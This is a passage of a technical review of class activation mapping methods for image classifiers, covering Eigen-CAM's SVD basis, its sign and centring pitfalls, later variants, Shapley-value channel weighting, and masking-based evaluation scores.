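Eigen-CAM first rearranges the feature maps into a matrix O. Each column is one channel's feature map written out as a list, and each row contains the responses of all the filters at one position. For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, O has 196 rows and 512 columns.

Many columns of O resemble each other. For example, a dog's head activates filters for muzzles, ears and fur at roughly the same positions, so their channels rise and fall together. Principal component analysis finds such groups by choosing the channel weights v that make the weighted sum of the channels, Ov, as large as possible, measured by the sum of its squared values over all positions. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise scaling up the weights would increase the result without limit. The best set of weights gives the first principal component. The second component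 uses the best weights at right angles to the first set, and so on.

A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition (SVD), finds all the components at once:

O = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V, the right singular vectors, are the sets of channel weights. The diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, which give the strength of each component, in descending order. The columns of U show where in the picture each component is active. The Eigen-CAM map is the projection of O on the first column of V:

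L = O v₁

Software then reshapes this list of numbers into a grid and enlarges it to the size of the picture. In the notation used for the other methods, the channel weight w_k is the k-th entry of v₁.

The first component can also be seen as a summary of the layer. It gives the closest possible copy of O that uses a single profile of channels, multiplied by a different number at each position. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD*, an online explainer, describes the first few terms of the decomposition as the most important parts of a matrix. The error of the copy is the square root of the sum of the squares of the remaining singular values, as Skoltech's *lecture 5* explains.

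Take a small layer with four positions and three channels. Two positions show a dog, one shows a cat and one shows background. The first two channels respond to the dog and the third responds to the cat:

O = [(2, 2, 0), (2, 2, 0), (0, 0, 2), (0, 0, 0)]

The first right singular vector is (0.71, 0.71, 0), so the first component combines only the two dog channels. The second is (0, 0, 1), the cat channel alone. Subtracting each channel's average beforehand changes the first component considerably, as the last column of the table shows.

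| Position | Activations | First component | Second component | First component, averages subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2, 2, 0 | 2.8 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Dog | 2, 2, 0 | 2.8 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Cat | 0, 0, 2 | 0 | 2 | −1.9 |
| Background | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.1 |

The Eigen-CAM map is 2.8, 2.8, 0, 0, which marks the dog. The singular values are 4 and 2, so the first component alone leaves an error with a Frobenius norm of 2, compared with about 4.5 for the whole matrix.

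### A request for the cat

Eigen-CAM's formula doesn't include a class, so a user who asks for a "cat" heatmap of this picture gets one that highlights the dog. The pytorch-grad-cam library still accepts a target class. In the file *eigen_cam.py* in Hugging Face's *AURA_CXR*, a copy of the library's code, the function that makes the map receives the target class but never uses it. The user gets no warning and may mistake the result for a cat heatmap.

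The cat still appears in the second component. Muhammad and Yeasin show the same effect in two photographs, where the first and second components mark different objects. But nothing in the method identifies the second component as the cat, so a person has to look at the maps and decide which object each one marks.

The object that causes the most activity appears in the first map. In the example, the dog activates 2 channels at 2 positions with an activation of 2, so the square of its singular value is 2 × 2 × 2² = 16. The cat activates one channel at one position with the same activation, so its square is 4. Larger objects therefore have an advantage, as do objects for which the network happens to have many filters. Activation counts most because it is squared. If the cat channel had an activation above 4, the first map would show the cat instead.

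A weakness of Eigen-CAM is that its map can change even when the network's scores don't. Suppose someone multiplies the cat filter by 3 and divides the next layer's weights for that channel by 3. With a ReLU in between, the network gives the same scores for every picture. But the cat's activation rises from 2 to 6, which makes its component the strongest, so the Eigen-CAM map moves from the dog to the cat. The original CAM method would still give the same map, because the smaller class weight cancels the larger activation.

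Eigen-CAM gives a pattern more weight when several channels repeat it, although Muhammad and Yeasin criticise Grad-CAM for ignoring redundancy when it weights channels. If the layer had only one dog channel, the square of the dog's singular value would be 8, and adding a second channel with identical values would double it to 16. Ablation-CAM has the opposite problem, because it can give two interchangeable channels a weight of zero each.

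### Two maps with equal claims

The SVD can return either v₁ or −v₁ as the first right singular vector, because reversing all the signs does not change the sum of squares. In the example, −v₁ gives the values −2.8, −2.8, 0, 0. CAM software normally sets negative values to zero before colouring the map, so this one would be blank. Muhammad and Yeasin give no rule for choosing the sign.

The sign is easy to choose when the feature maps come out of a ReLU. Because no activation is negative, making the negative entries of v positive never reduces the sum of squares. So there is always a best v without negative entries, and its map has no negative values either. If the first singular value is larger than the second, the only other possible map is the same one with every sign reversed. Software could check whether the map is negative and, if so, multiply it by −1.

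The pytorch-grad-cam library works differently. AiTLAS, an Earth observation toolbox whose heatmap code is based on the library, centres the matrix before the SVD by subtracting each column's average. According to a comment in the code, centring seems to be important because "Otherwise the image returned is negative". The code then projects the centred matrix on the first right singular vector, sets negative values to zero and scales the rest to the range from 0 to 1, without ever checking the sign.

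Principal component analysis normally starts by centring the data, which means subtracting the average row from every row. The first component is then the direction in which the rows vary most around their average. Without centring, it is the direction that captures the largest sum of squares, including the contribution of the average. Muhammad and Yeasin write of the "direction of maximum variation", which suggests centring, but their formulas don't subtract the average.

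Centring prevents a blank heatmap, because the values of a centred map add up to zero, so unless they are all zero, some are positive. But it also removes the safe choice of sign, which is a worse fault. In the example, subtracting the three channels' averages of 1, 1 and 0.5 gives a first component with weights 0.64, 0.64 and −0.41, and a map of 1.5, 1.5, −1.9, −1.1. Clipping the negative values leaves only the dog, as it should. With the opposite sign, clipping leaves 0, 0, 1.9, 1.1, and the heatmap marks the cat and the empty background.

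A reversed map is harder to recognise as an error than a blank one, because it looks like any other heatmap. In a photograph of a single object, it would suggest that the network relied on the surroundings. How often this happens depends on which of the two vectors the SVD routine returns. For ReLU layers, leaving out the centring and reversing any negative map would avoid both faults. In vision transformers, activations have both signs, so there may be no vector that makes the whole map positive, and some convention for choosing the sign is needed.

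### The case for ignoring the class

Muhammad and Yeasin present the missing class as the method's strength, because the features can be right even when the head classifies them wrongly.

Muhammad and Yeasin illustrate this with two photographs that VGG-16 misclassified. For the first, the network gave "dogsled" a probability of 0.543 and "collie" 0.133, and the Eigen-CAM map marked the collie. For the second, the top class was "stole" at 0.153, ahead of "kimono" at 0.063 and "Windsor tie" at 0.055, and the map marked the tie. The Grad-CAM maps did not single out these objects. Muhammad and Yeasin also altered pictures imperceptibly to fool the classifier, and the Eigen-CAM maps hardly changed.

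The collie example is weaker evidence for Eigen-CAM than it appears. Eigen-CAM marked the region of strongest activity in the layer, and people who could see the photograph identified that region as a collie. A user could also request a Grad-CAM map for "collie", so a poor map for the wrong top class would not prove that the gradients could not be used to locate the dog. Eigen-CAM also avoids only the errors made by the classification head. If the convolutional layers respond to the wrong thing, the map will be wrong too.

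Someone looking at a misclassified picture usually wants to know what caused the mistake. Eigen-CAM doesn't use the network's head, so errors there don't affect the map and can't be found from it. Suppose two networks share their convolutional layers but have different heads, and one classifies the picture of the dog and the cat as "dog" while the other classifies it as "cat". Eigen-CAM gives the same map for both, so the map cannot explain why either class was predicted.

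Omae and Takahashi (2025), in *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers*, say that Eigen-CAM does not reflect what contributed to the class prediction. The PyPI page for pytorch-grad-cam, *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, describes the method as having "no class discrimination" but adds that it "seems to give great results". Eigen-CAM can give good results without using the class because many ImageNet photographs have one prominent object, which the network usually classifies correctly, so the strongest activity and the evidence for the top class tend to be in the same place. This overlap depends on the image and can fail when there are two objects or the label depends on a small detail. Other methods are designed to distinguish similar classes, such as Finer-CAM, which Eshghi and colleagues describe as explaining why a class scores higher than a similar one,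 instead of explaining the class's score alone.

### Networks that have no classes

A class-agnostic map has an advantage for networks that have no class scores to explain. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) studied one such family in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*. Contrastive learning trains a network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar pictures get similar lists. In the supervised version, pictures with the same label count as similar. During training, the network outputs an embedding of 128 numbers, none of which stands for a class.

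Grad-CAM has no logit to differentiate in such a network. To use it, Arrighi and colleagues trained a linear classifier separately on the finished encoder's output, attached it to the encoder, and took the gradients of its logits. The resulting maps therefore depend partly on a layer that was not in the original network. Arrighi and colleagues included Eigen-CAM because it worked without any addition.

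They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and ResNet-50 on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. They trained one version of each network in the usual way and two with different contrastive methods, giving six comparisons of Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM. Eigen-CAM did better in all six on their entropy measure, where a lower score means a more compact heatmap. When they added faint noise to the pictures, Eigen-CAM's maps also changed less in five of the six. For the conventionally trained ResNet-50, for example, the similarity between the maps before and after the noise was 0.61 with Eigen-CAM and 0.38 with Grad-CAM.

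Arrighi and colleagues nevertheless judge Grad-CAM better overall, partly because a user can direct it to a class. They could not score Eigen-CAM on how much its maps differ between classes. Grad-CAM also did better in their pixel-flipping test of faithfulness on the ImageNet subset. Compactness and stability are weak evidence that a map is right, since a method that always marked the centre of the picture would be perfectly stable.

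They may also have measured a different version of Eigen-CAM from the one they describe. They describe the map as the first column of U, which equals O v₁ up to a constant factor, and don't mention centring, but they made the maps with pytorch-grad-cam. If their version of the library centred the activations as the AiTLAS code does, it also set every position on the negative side of the component to zero. That would have made the maps more compact, and some could have had the wrong sign.

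### Bringing the class back

The simplest successor, Eigen-Grad-CAM, multiplies the activations by the gradients of a class score before the SVD, so the map can differ between classes. The file *eigen_grad_cam.py* in *AURA_CXR* on Hugging Face differs from the Eigen-CAM code in little more than this multiplication. The description on PyPI calls the result similar to Grad-CAM "but cleaner".

Multiplying by the gradients restores only part of the class information, though. In a network that ends in pooling and one fully connected layer, the gradient for a channel is the same at every position, so the multiplication only rescales each column of O. A negative gradient also reverses the signs in its column, but the SVD can cancel this by reversing the sign of the matching entry of v₁. The map therefore depends on the size of the gradients but not their sign.

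Suppose the "cat" weights of the three channels in the example are −1, −1 and 1, so the dog counts against "cat". The CAM map is then −4, −4, 2, 0, and the ReLU leaves only the cat. The first component of the rescaled matrix still has the values 2.8, 2.8, 0, 0, or the same with the signs reversed. Depending on the sign, Eigen-Grad-CAM for "cat" therefore highlights either the dog again or nothing at all. If the weights were 0.2, 0.2 and 1, it would highlight the cat, because the dog columns would be much weaker.

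The same issue affects eigen_smooth, a pytorch-grad-cam option recommended on the package's PyPI page for removing noise from the maps of other methods. In the AiTLAS version of the code, the option multiplies each feature map by its channel weight, then takes the first principal component instead of adding the maps up. With Ablation-CAM, this discards the difference between a channel that raises the logit and one that lowers it, so the result is no longer an Ablation-CAM map in the original sense.

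In *Seg-Eigen-CAM*, Chung and Ying (2025) adapt the method to semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel instead of one class to the whole picture. They argue that independence from the class, an advantage in ordinary classification, becomes a limitation here because the network must handle several classes in one picture. They sum the class score over a chosen region, such as all the pixels of one object, and take the gradient of this sum at every position. They then multiply the gradient's absolute value by the activations and apply the SVD.

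Chung and Ying drop the sign deliberately, because features with strongly negative gradients also influence the output. The heatmap then mixes evidence for the class with evidence against it, so a region that strongly lowers the score for "cat" can appear as hot as the cat itself.

They also correct the map's sign, reversing it unless its highest value is larger than the absolute value of its lowest. Without centring, this works reliably for ReLU layers, because activations and absolute gradients are never negative and so the map has only one sign. With centring, the rule can choose the wrong sign. In the example, the centred map runs from −1.9 to 1.5, so the rule would reverse it and mark the cat and the background. An object that fills most of the picture causes the same problem. A single channel with the values 2, 2, 2 and 0 becomes 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5 after centring, and the rule would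 mark the one position where there is no object.

*DecomCAM* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) starts with maps that are already specific to a class. It uses the SVD to split these into several orthogonal maps, then combines them. The SVD therefore only separates patterns within the class.

### Curved patterns and further components

KPCA-CAM keeps the class out and changes the kind of pattern the method looks for. Karmani, Sivakaran and colleagues (2024), in *KPCA-CAM*, object that Eigen-CAM can only form a weighted sum of channels, while the features in a network have more complicated, nonlinear relationships. They replace ordinary principal component analysis with kernel PCA, which starts from a table K of how similar every position is to every other. The map is the first eigenvector of this table multiplied by the table itself:

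L = K V₁

Multiplying a matrix by its own eigenvector only rescales the eigenvector, so the map is V₁ times a constant. If similarity is measured by multiplying the activations at two positions channel by channel and summing the products, this map is the Eigen-CAM map up to scale. Other measures of similarity, called kernels, give new maps. Karmani and colleagues tried the sigmoid kernel and the radial basis function (RBF) kernel. The sigmoid kernel takes a tenth of the same sum of products, adds an offset and applies tanh. The RBF kernel depends on the distance between the activations at two positions and equals 1 when they are identical.

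The argument from nonlinearity is not very strong for current networks. Where the head consists of pooling and one fully connected layer, it only computes weighted sums of the last feature maps, so the classifier does not use nonlinear patterns in them. The sigmoid kernel may instead help by evening out the heat. For example, if one channel has activations of 1, 5 and 10 at three positions, Eigen-CAM gives these positions 10, 50 and 100 percent of the peak heat, while the sigmoid kernel with an offset of zero gives them about 53, 93 and 100 percent. This fits the results of Karmani and colleagues, who report that Eigen-CAM finds the object but covers too little of it, and that the sigmoid version agrees better with object boxes.

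The RBF version did less well in the same test. Karmani and colleagues suspect that it overfits and picks up noise. The formula suggests another possible cause, which is how the kernel handles positions where no channel is active. Eigen-CAM always gives these positions zero heat. The RBF kernel gives any two of them the highest possible similarity, so a large, uniform background can form a strong pattern of its own. Centring the table could change this, but the published formula doesn't centre it.

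Safavigerdini, Yaghooti and colleagues (2025), in *GFR-CAM*, object to reducing a picture to a single map, which they call "explanatory tunnel vision". Their method produces a series of maps, the first of which is analogous to the Eigen-CAM map. It then subtracts everything this map accounts for from the activations, finds the strongest pattern in what is left, and repeats. In their examples, the maps separate a lizard's head from its limbs, or mark the objects in a crowded scene one by one.

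Safavigerdini and colleagues present this procedure, Gram-Schmidt orthogonalization, as an alternative to principal component analysis, whose later components they say often represent noise. But they chose the linear version as the best compromise between speed and quality, and that version gives the same components as principal component analysis, because subtracting the first component from O leaves a matrix whose strongest pattern is the second component of O. In the example, removing the dog leaves only the row (0, 0, 2), and the next map is 0, 0, 2, 0, as in the table. GFR-CAM is therefore Eigen-CAM without centring, continued past the first component.

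On a Swin Transformer, masking pictures with the second map nonetheless gave a reported Average Drop of 80.43 percent for GFR-CAM and 91.31 percent for Eigen-CAM. The scores should be equal if both methods followed their formulas, so the gap probably comes from the software. The most obvious possible causes are differences in centring and signs.

The sign also matters more for later components than for the first. If a dog and a cat share a channel for fur, their patterns overlap, and the second map must contain both positive and negative values. Suppose the two dog rows are (2, 0, 1), the cat row is (0, 2, 1) and the background row is zero, with fur as the third channel. The first map is about 2.2, 2.2, 0.8, 0 and the second is about −0.4, −0.4, 2.1, 0. If the sign is reversed and negative values are clipped, the second map shows only the dog, and rescaling the colours displays its value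 of 0.4 at maximum intensity.

A series of maps gives the user more to look at, and in the first example it recovers the cat that Eigen-CAM left out, but none of the maps is connected to a class. Safavigerdini and colleagues recommend stopping after the third map because later ones often marked features that earlier maps already covered.

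## What mathematical analysis shows about the weights

Whether a gradient gives a channel the wrong weight depends on the operations between the target layer and the logit. For some heads, simple algebra is enough to determine this, and the result does not always support the critics of gradients.

### A head that cannot saturate

Take the now standard head of average pooling and one linear layer, with the target layer directly before it. If m_k is the average activation of channel k and w_k is its class weight, the logit is

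y = Σ_k w_k · m_k + b

where b is a constant. Setting channel k to zero deletes one term of the sum and leaves the others as they were, so the logit falls by

y − y_k = w_k · m_k

The gradient at each of the Z positions of the map is w_k / Z. Multiplying it by the map's total activation, Z · m_k, gives exactly the drop in the class score caused by removing the channel, so removing the channel adds no information to the gradient.

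In the toy layer with the whisker and spoke maps, removing the whisker map lowers the "cat" logit by 0.75 and removing the spoke map raises it by 0.4. Dividing each drop by the sum of the map's activations, 6 for whiskers and 4 for spokes, gives 0.125 and −0.1, which are the Grad-CAM weights. In *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020) prove that the weights match in every network with this kind of head. Ablation-CAM therefore gives the same heatmap as CAM and Grad-CAM if it divides each drop by the map's L1 norm, which equals the sum of its activations when none is negative.

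Desai and Ramaswamy divide by the logit instead, so a channel's activation counts twice. If two channels have the same class weight and one is ten times as active, the more active channel contributes ten times as much to the logit. CAM gives it ten times the heat, but Ablation-CAM as published gives it a hundred times. Dividing by the Euclidean norm in their original slope formula would not recover CAM either. On a 14 by 14 map, that norm gives a channel with evenly spread activity 14 times the weight of a channel active at only one position, even if their class weights are equal.

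So saturation is no reason to avoid gradients of the logit in a ResNet whose target layer comes directly before the pooling. Ablation-CAM's heatmap may still differ from Grad-CAM's there, but only because of its divisor. The algebra does not apply to Score-CAM, whose masked images pass through all the nonlinear convolutional layers before they reach the head, or to Eigen-CAM, which never uses w_k.

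### A head that saturates

Now put a ceiling on the score:

y = min(1, (a₁ + a₂) / 2)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the activations of two channels. One ReLU is enough to cap the score at 1, since min(1, z) = 1 − max(0, 1 − z). The table shows two cases in which the channels together would raise the score well above 1 without the cap.

| Channel and activation | Gradient | Drop when removed | Score when kept alone | Shapley value |
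|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal pair: 2.4 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Unequal pair: 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Equal pair: 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Equal pair: 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The unequal pair is a case of saturation. Both gradients are zero, so the Grad-CAM map is blank. Removing the stronger channel lowers the score to 0.3, so Ablation-CAM gives that channel a positive weight.

The two equal channels are redundant, so Ablation-CAM's map is as blank as Grad-CAM's. Keeping one channel at a time gives too much credit instead, because each channel is credited with the full score of 1, for a total of 2.

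The Shapley value, a way of dividing a joint result that comes from cooperative game theory, avoids both faults by considering every order in which the channels could arrive. Start with an empty layer and a score of 0. If the channel with activation 2.4 arrives first, it raises the score to 1 and the other adds nothing. If the channel with 0.6 arrives first, it raises the score to 0.3, and the stronger one adds the remaining 0.7. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.85 and 0.15. In the equal pair, whichever channel arrives first takes all the credit, so each gets half. For any number of channels,

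φ_k = average over all orders of [ F(S and k) − F(S) ]

where S is the set of channels that arrive before k, and F is the score that the head gives when only the listed channels are present.

With two channels, the Shapley value is the mean of the removal and keep-alone columns. Englebert and colleagues apply a similar idea to the image, with a combined weight that adds the effect of showing a region to the effect of hiding it. But their weight leaves out the many combinations that a layer of 512 channels has between keeping only one channel and removing only that channel.

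*Shap-CAM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists four properties that only the Shapley value satisfies together. A player that never changes the result gets nothing, and players with identical roles get equal shares. If the result is a weighted sum of two functions, the shares are the same weighted sum of the shares for each function. The shares also add up to the score with all players minus the score with none. Removing one player at a time gives shares with every property except the last. In the table, these shares account for 0.7 of the score in one case and none in the other.

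The uniqueness proof leaves open what counts as a player and what it means for a player to be absent. The players could be channels or positions in the picture, and an absent one could be set to zero or to some average. Evaluating every subset of players is also impractical, because 512 channels have about 10^154 subsets. People who want Shapley values therefore have to sample random orders of the players or find a shortcut.

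### Shapley values as channel weights

In *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, Jung and Oh (2021) treat the channels as players and make a channel absent by setting it to zero. Since a CAM heatmap is a weighted sum of feature maps, they argue that it is natural to approximate the class score by a sum too, with a constant plus one number for each channel that is present. These numbers must be the Shapley values if the sum is to have properties much like those above, so Jung and Oh use the Shapley values as the channel weights.

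To test whether such weights make better heatmaps, they estimated the weights on VGG-16 from 1, 10 and 100 random orders and measured Average Drop on 1,000 pictures from each of three collections. Going from 1 to 100 orders lowered Average Drop from 22.93 to 16.71 percent on PASCAL VOC and from 23.98 to 18.27 percent on COCO, two collections whose pictures often contain several objects. On ImageNet it fell only from 28.16 to 27.48 percent, so a single random order, which gives a very rough estimate, did almost as well as 100.

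The practical method, LIFT-CAM, replaces the sampling with one backward pass. It uses DeepLIFT, an older technique that compares the network's activations with a reference, here a layer of zeros. At each nonlinear unit, DeepLIFT divides the change in output by the change in input and uses this average slope in place of the gradient. It multiplies the slopes back through the head to get a contribution for every position of every map. LIFT-CAM then adds up the contributions within each map to get that channel's weight.

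In the example with activations 2.4 and 0.6, the input to the ceiling rises from 0 to 1.5 and the output from 0 to 1, so the average slope is two thirds. The channels supply 1.2 and 0.3 of the input, so their contributions are 0.8 and 0.2. These contributions add up to 1 and are close to the Shapley values of 0.85 and 0.15. For the equal pair, DeepLIFT gives exactly 0.5 each. The error can grow when several nonlinear layers follow one another, but the head of VGG-16 has few of them. For a linear head, Jung and Oh state that LIFT-CAM gives the exact Shapley values.

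They then compared the weights of six methods with Shapley values estimated from 10,000 random orders, using VGG-16 and 500 pictures from each collection. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Method | ImageNet | PASCAL VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT-CAM | 0.980 | 0.918 | 0.924 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.972 | 0.888 | 0.908 |
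| Grad-CAM | 0.489 | 0.404 | 0.441 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.406 | 0.327 | 0.350 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.385 | 0.329 | 0.412 |
| Score-CAM | 0.195 | 0.181 | 0.157 |

The comparison with Shapley values unfairly favours Ablation-CAM over Grad-CAM, because a Shapley value is a channel's whole contribution to the score, while a Grad-CAM weight is a contribution per unit of activation. For example, if a linear head has ten channels with equal class weights and only one is active, Grad-CAM gives all ten the same weight. The Shapley values of the nine inactive channels are zero, so the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights is only 0.32. The heatmaps are still identical, because an inactive channel adds nothing to the heatmap whatever its weight.

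The same mismatch also affects LIFT-CAM. In a linear head, the Shapley value of a channel is w_k · m_k, which is the Ablation-CAM weight before division by the logit. As long as the logit is positive, LIFT-CAM and the published Ablation-CAM therefore produce the same heatmap, and both count a channel's strength twice. Eshghi and colleagues say that LIFT-CAM gives the weights a clearer additive meaning. The weights do add up to the score (less the score of an empty layer), but the heatmap loses this additive meaning when each weight is multiplied by its map. Dividing each Shapley value by its map's total activation would fix this, and on a linear head it would give CAM.

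The table shows little difference between Ablation-CAM and LIFT-CAM. Jung and Oh attribute the gap to Ablation-CAM's weights not adding up to the score. But cosine similarity is unaffected by a factor shared by all the weights, so only errors that differ between channels can lower it. Redundancy is one likely source of such errors. Ablation-CAM's similarity on ImageNet is still 0.972. In the last layer of VGG-16, removing one channel at a time apparently gives almost the same weights as thousands of random orders, so pairs like the equal one above cannot be common among the most important channels.

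Score-CAM's low similarity to Shapley values is less surprising because its softmax weights, unlike Shapley values, are never negative. The low similarity is a fault only if the weight is meant to measure the channel itself rather than the region it highlights.

### Two demands on a heatmap

Fu and colleagues avoid the mismatch of units by placing their demands on the heat that a channel adds instead of on its weight. They call the demands axioms. Sensitivity requires the total heat from a channel to equal the drop in the logit when that channel is set to zero:

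w_k · Σ_ij A_k(i, j) = y − y_k

Conservation requires the heat of the whole map, before the ReLU, to add up to the logit y.

Ablation-CAM satisfies sensitivity by construction when each channel's drop is divided by the L1 norm of its map. The published version divides by y instead, so the heat from a channel is the drop multiplied by the map's total activation and divided by y. This equals the drop only if the map adds up to y, so the published version does not satisfy sensitivity in general. Fu and colleagues tested the L1 version under the name Ablation-CAM, so their favourable results do not automatically apply to the version Desai and Ramaswamy published.

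The two axioms can also contradict each other. A heatmap can satisfy both only if the drops from removing each channel alone add up to the logit. In the example with the ceiling they add up to 0.7 or 0 instead of 1, so no choice of weights works. Sensitivity also assumes that removing one channel at a time is the right way to measure importance. For the equal pair, it requires both channels to contribute zero heat, which leaves the score of 1 unexplained. Shapley values must add up to the logit but need not equal the single drops.

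XGrad-CAM, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, aims to satisfy both axioms approximately with gradients. They prove that in a network whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs, the logit equals the sum of every activation times its gradient, plus a term that collects the effects of the constants in the later layers. They choose the weight so that each channel's heat equals its part of this sum:

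w_k = Σ_ij g_k(i, j) · A_k(i, j) / Σ_ij A_k(i, j)

where g_k is the gradient at each position. This is an average of the gradients in which active positions count for more. Suppose a map has activations of 0 and 4 with gradients of −1 and 0.5. Grad-CAM takes the plain average, −0.25, and treats the channel as evidence against the class. XGrad-CAM ignores the gradient at the silent position and gives a weight of 0.5.

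Fu and colleagues measured how far heatmaps for VGG-16's top class deviated from each axiom on the ImageNet validation images. The sensitivity error is the absolute difference between a channel's total heat and the drop in the logit when that channel is removed, summed over all channels and divided by the sum of the absolute drops. The conservation error is the absolute difference between the heatmap's total and the logit, divided by the absolute value of the logit.

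| Method | Sensitivity error | Conservation error |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation-CAM with L1 norm | 0 | 0.145 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.313 | 0.303 |
| Grad-CAM++ | far above 1 | far above 1 |

An XGrad-CAM channel's heat is the drop in class score predicted by extending the gradient in a straight line until the channel's activations reach zero. This prediction would fail badly if saturation were widespread, but in the last layer of VGG-16 its error was 0.085, less than a tenth. Most of Grad-CAM's larger error must therefore come from taking a plain average over positions, which is unrelated to saturation.

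XGrad-CAM's cosine similarity on ImageNet was only 0.406, lower than Grad-CAM's, even though its heat per channel closely matches the removal drops on the same network, and those drops closely match the Shapley values. The mismatch of units is the most plausible reason.

An average error of 0.085 does not rule out saturation for individual channels. Fu and colleagues found larger relative errors for some channels, usually those whose removal hardly changed the score. They also found that the term for the constants is small in the last layer but large in earlier ones, where their derivation no longer justifies the weights. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) criticizes XGrad-CAM for still depending on reliable gradients. In the example with the ceiling, XGrad-CAM would give both channels a weight of zero, just as Grad-CAM does.

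### Positions as players

Cai makes the most direct theoretical argument for gradients, treating the positions in the target layer as players. A position is present if all channels keep their activations there, and absent if those activations are all zero. This suits a heatmap better than Jung and Oh's choice of players, because a heatmap assigns numbers to positions rather than channels.

Cai approximates the score by a first-order Taylor expansion, which follows the gradient at the full set of activations in a straight line. Under this approximation a position adds the same amount in every order of arrival, so averaging over the orders is trivial. The Shapley value of position j is

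φ_j = Σ_k g_k(j) · A_k(j)

This is the value that HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, assigns to the position before the final ReLU. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position. Grad-CAM instead averages the gradients over each map, which loses the link to the Shapley value but keeps the shape of each feature map. Cai accepts this trade on the grounds that the activations are more dependable than the gradients.

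If the target layer comes directly before the pooling, the gradient is the same at every position, so there is no trade-off. The approximation is also exact, because the head is linear. For such networks, Grad-CAM therefore gives every position its exact Shapley value, up to a constant factor, before the ReLU removes the negative values. In the toy layer, the Shapley values of the four positions are −0.3, 0.5, 0 and 0.15. They add up to the logit of 0.35, and each is a quarter of the corresponding CAM value.

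Shap-CAM, by Zheng and colleagues, also treats positions as players but uses no gradients. It samples random orders, adds positions one by one, and runs the head as it goes. An absent position takes the average value of the feature map instead of zero. In a network that ends in average pooling, if every channel uses its own average, a layer with all positions absent has the same pooled values as the original, so it gets the same class score. The Shapley values must then add up to zero. Each one shows whether a position supports the class more or less than an average position does, not how the score came about.

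For other heads, Cai's derivation has the same weakness that started the debate. The gradient describes small changes around the full set of activations, but most coalitions in a Shapley value leave out a large part of the layer. The theorem assumes the approximation and does not bound its error. If the example with the ceiling is spread over two positions instead of two channels, the first-order values are 0 and 0, while the true values are 0.85 and 0.15.

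Cai's own method, ShapleyCAM, adds a second-order term that corrects for curvature. In place of the gradient g it uses

g − ½ H x

where x is the list of all activations and H, the Hessian matrix, contains the second derivatives of the score. If the score were the square of a single activation of 2, the gradient times the activation would be 8, twice the true contribution of 4. The correction brings it to exactly 4.

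The second-derivative correction does not help with a ReLU, however. A head built from ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear, so the second derivatives of its logit are zero wherever they exist, including where the logit is flat at its ceiling. The correction does not vanish entirely in Cai's experiments, because Cai explains the sum of the logit and the logarithm of the class probability. With such a head, all the curvature in this sum comes from the softmax, and it approaches zero when the network is nearly certain of its answer.

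The measured gains fit this account. Cai tested the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and scored the heatmaps from 0 to 100 on a combination of preserved confidence, consistency and simplicity. ShapleyCAM raised the score from 77.10 to 77.22 on ResNet-18 and from 78.64 to 78.77 on ResNet-50 when the target layer was the one before pooling.

The results differ for Swin Transformers, vision transformers that compare patches within small windows, when a self-attention step lies between the target layer and the score. Cai tested this using the first normalization layer of the last block. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM scored 27.44 and ShapleyCAM 48.44, but a control that gave every channel a random weight between −1 and 1 scored 48.24. On Swin-S, the three scores were 35.16, 49.03 and 49.21. Cai suspects that self-attention is too complex for polynomial approximations to capture. If so, measuring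 the effect of actually removing a channel has its best chance of beating a gradient here, but Cai left out the gradient-free methods because they take too long to run.

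## Masking experiments and what their scores measure

Most of the evidence that one CAM method is more faithful than another comes from masking experiments. Researchers hide part of a picture according to its heatmap, run the network again and record how the class score changes. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM owe much of their reputation to these experiments, but on some of these tests a heatmap that contains no information about the network scores better than either method.

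### Four scores from masked pictures

Average Drop measures how much of the class probability is lost when only the highlighted region stays visible. The heatmap, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, serves as the mask, and multiplying the picture by it fades out the cold areas. If Y_i is the class probability for picture i and O_i is the probability for its masked copy, the score over N pictures is

Average Drop = (100 / N) · Σ_i max(0, Y_i − O_i) / Y_i

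Average Increase, or increase in confidence, is the percentage of pictures whose probability rises under the mask:

Average Increase = (100 / N) · (number of pictures with O_i > Y_i)

If masking lowers the class probability for one picture from 0.8 to 0.6 and raises it for another from 0.5 to 0.7, the drops are 25 percent and zero. The Average Drop is therefore 12.5 percent and the Average Increase is 50 percent. Each drop is a fraction of the original probability, so a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as one from 0.9 to 0.45.

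Insertion and deletion work in steps. For deletion, researchers remove the hottest pixels first, often 1 percent of the picture at a time, and note the class probability p_t after each step. The score is the area under this curve, which is roughly its average height over the T steps:

Deletion ≈ (1 / (T + 1)) · Σ_t p_t

Deletion removes the hottest pixels first. If the heatmap picks out the pixels that matter, the probability falls early, so a lower score is better. Over four steps, probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0 average to a deletion score of 0.28, while a slower decline of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 gives 0.52. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred picture and adds the hottest pixels first, so a higher score is better.

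Insertion and deletion scores depend only on how the heatmap ranks the pixels, while Average Drop and Average Increase depend on the heat values. Squaring every value of a heatmap doesn't change its insertion and deletion scores, but it darkens the mask everywhere between the extremes, which will usually make the Average Drop worse.

### The founding results

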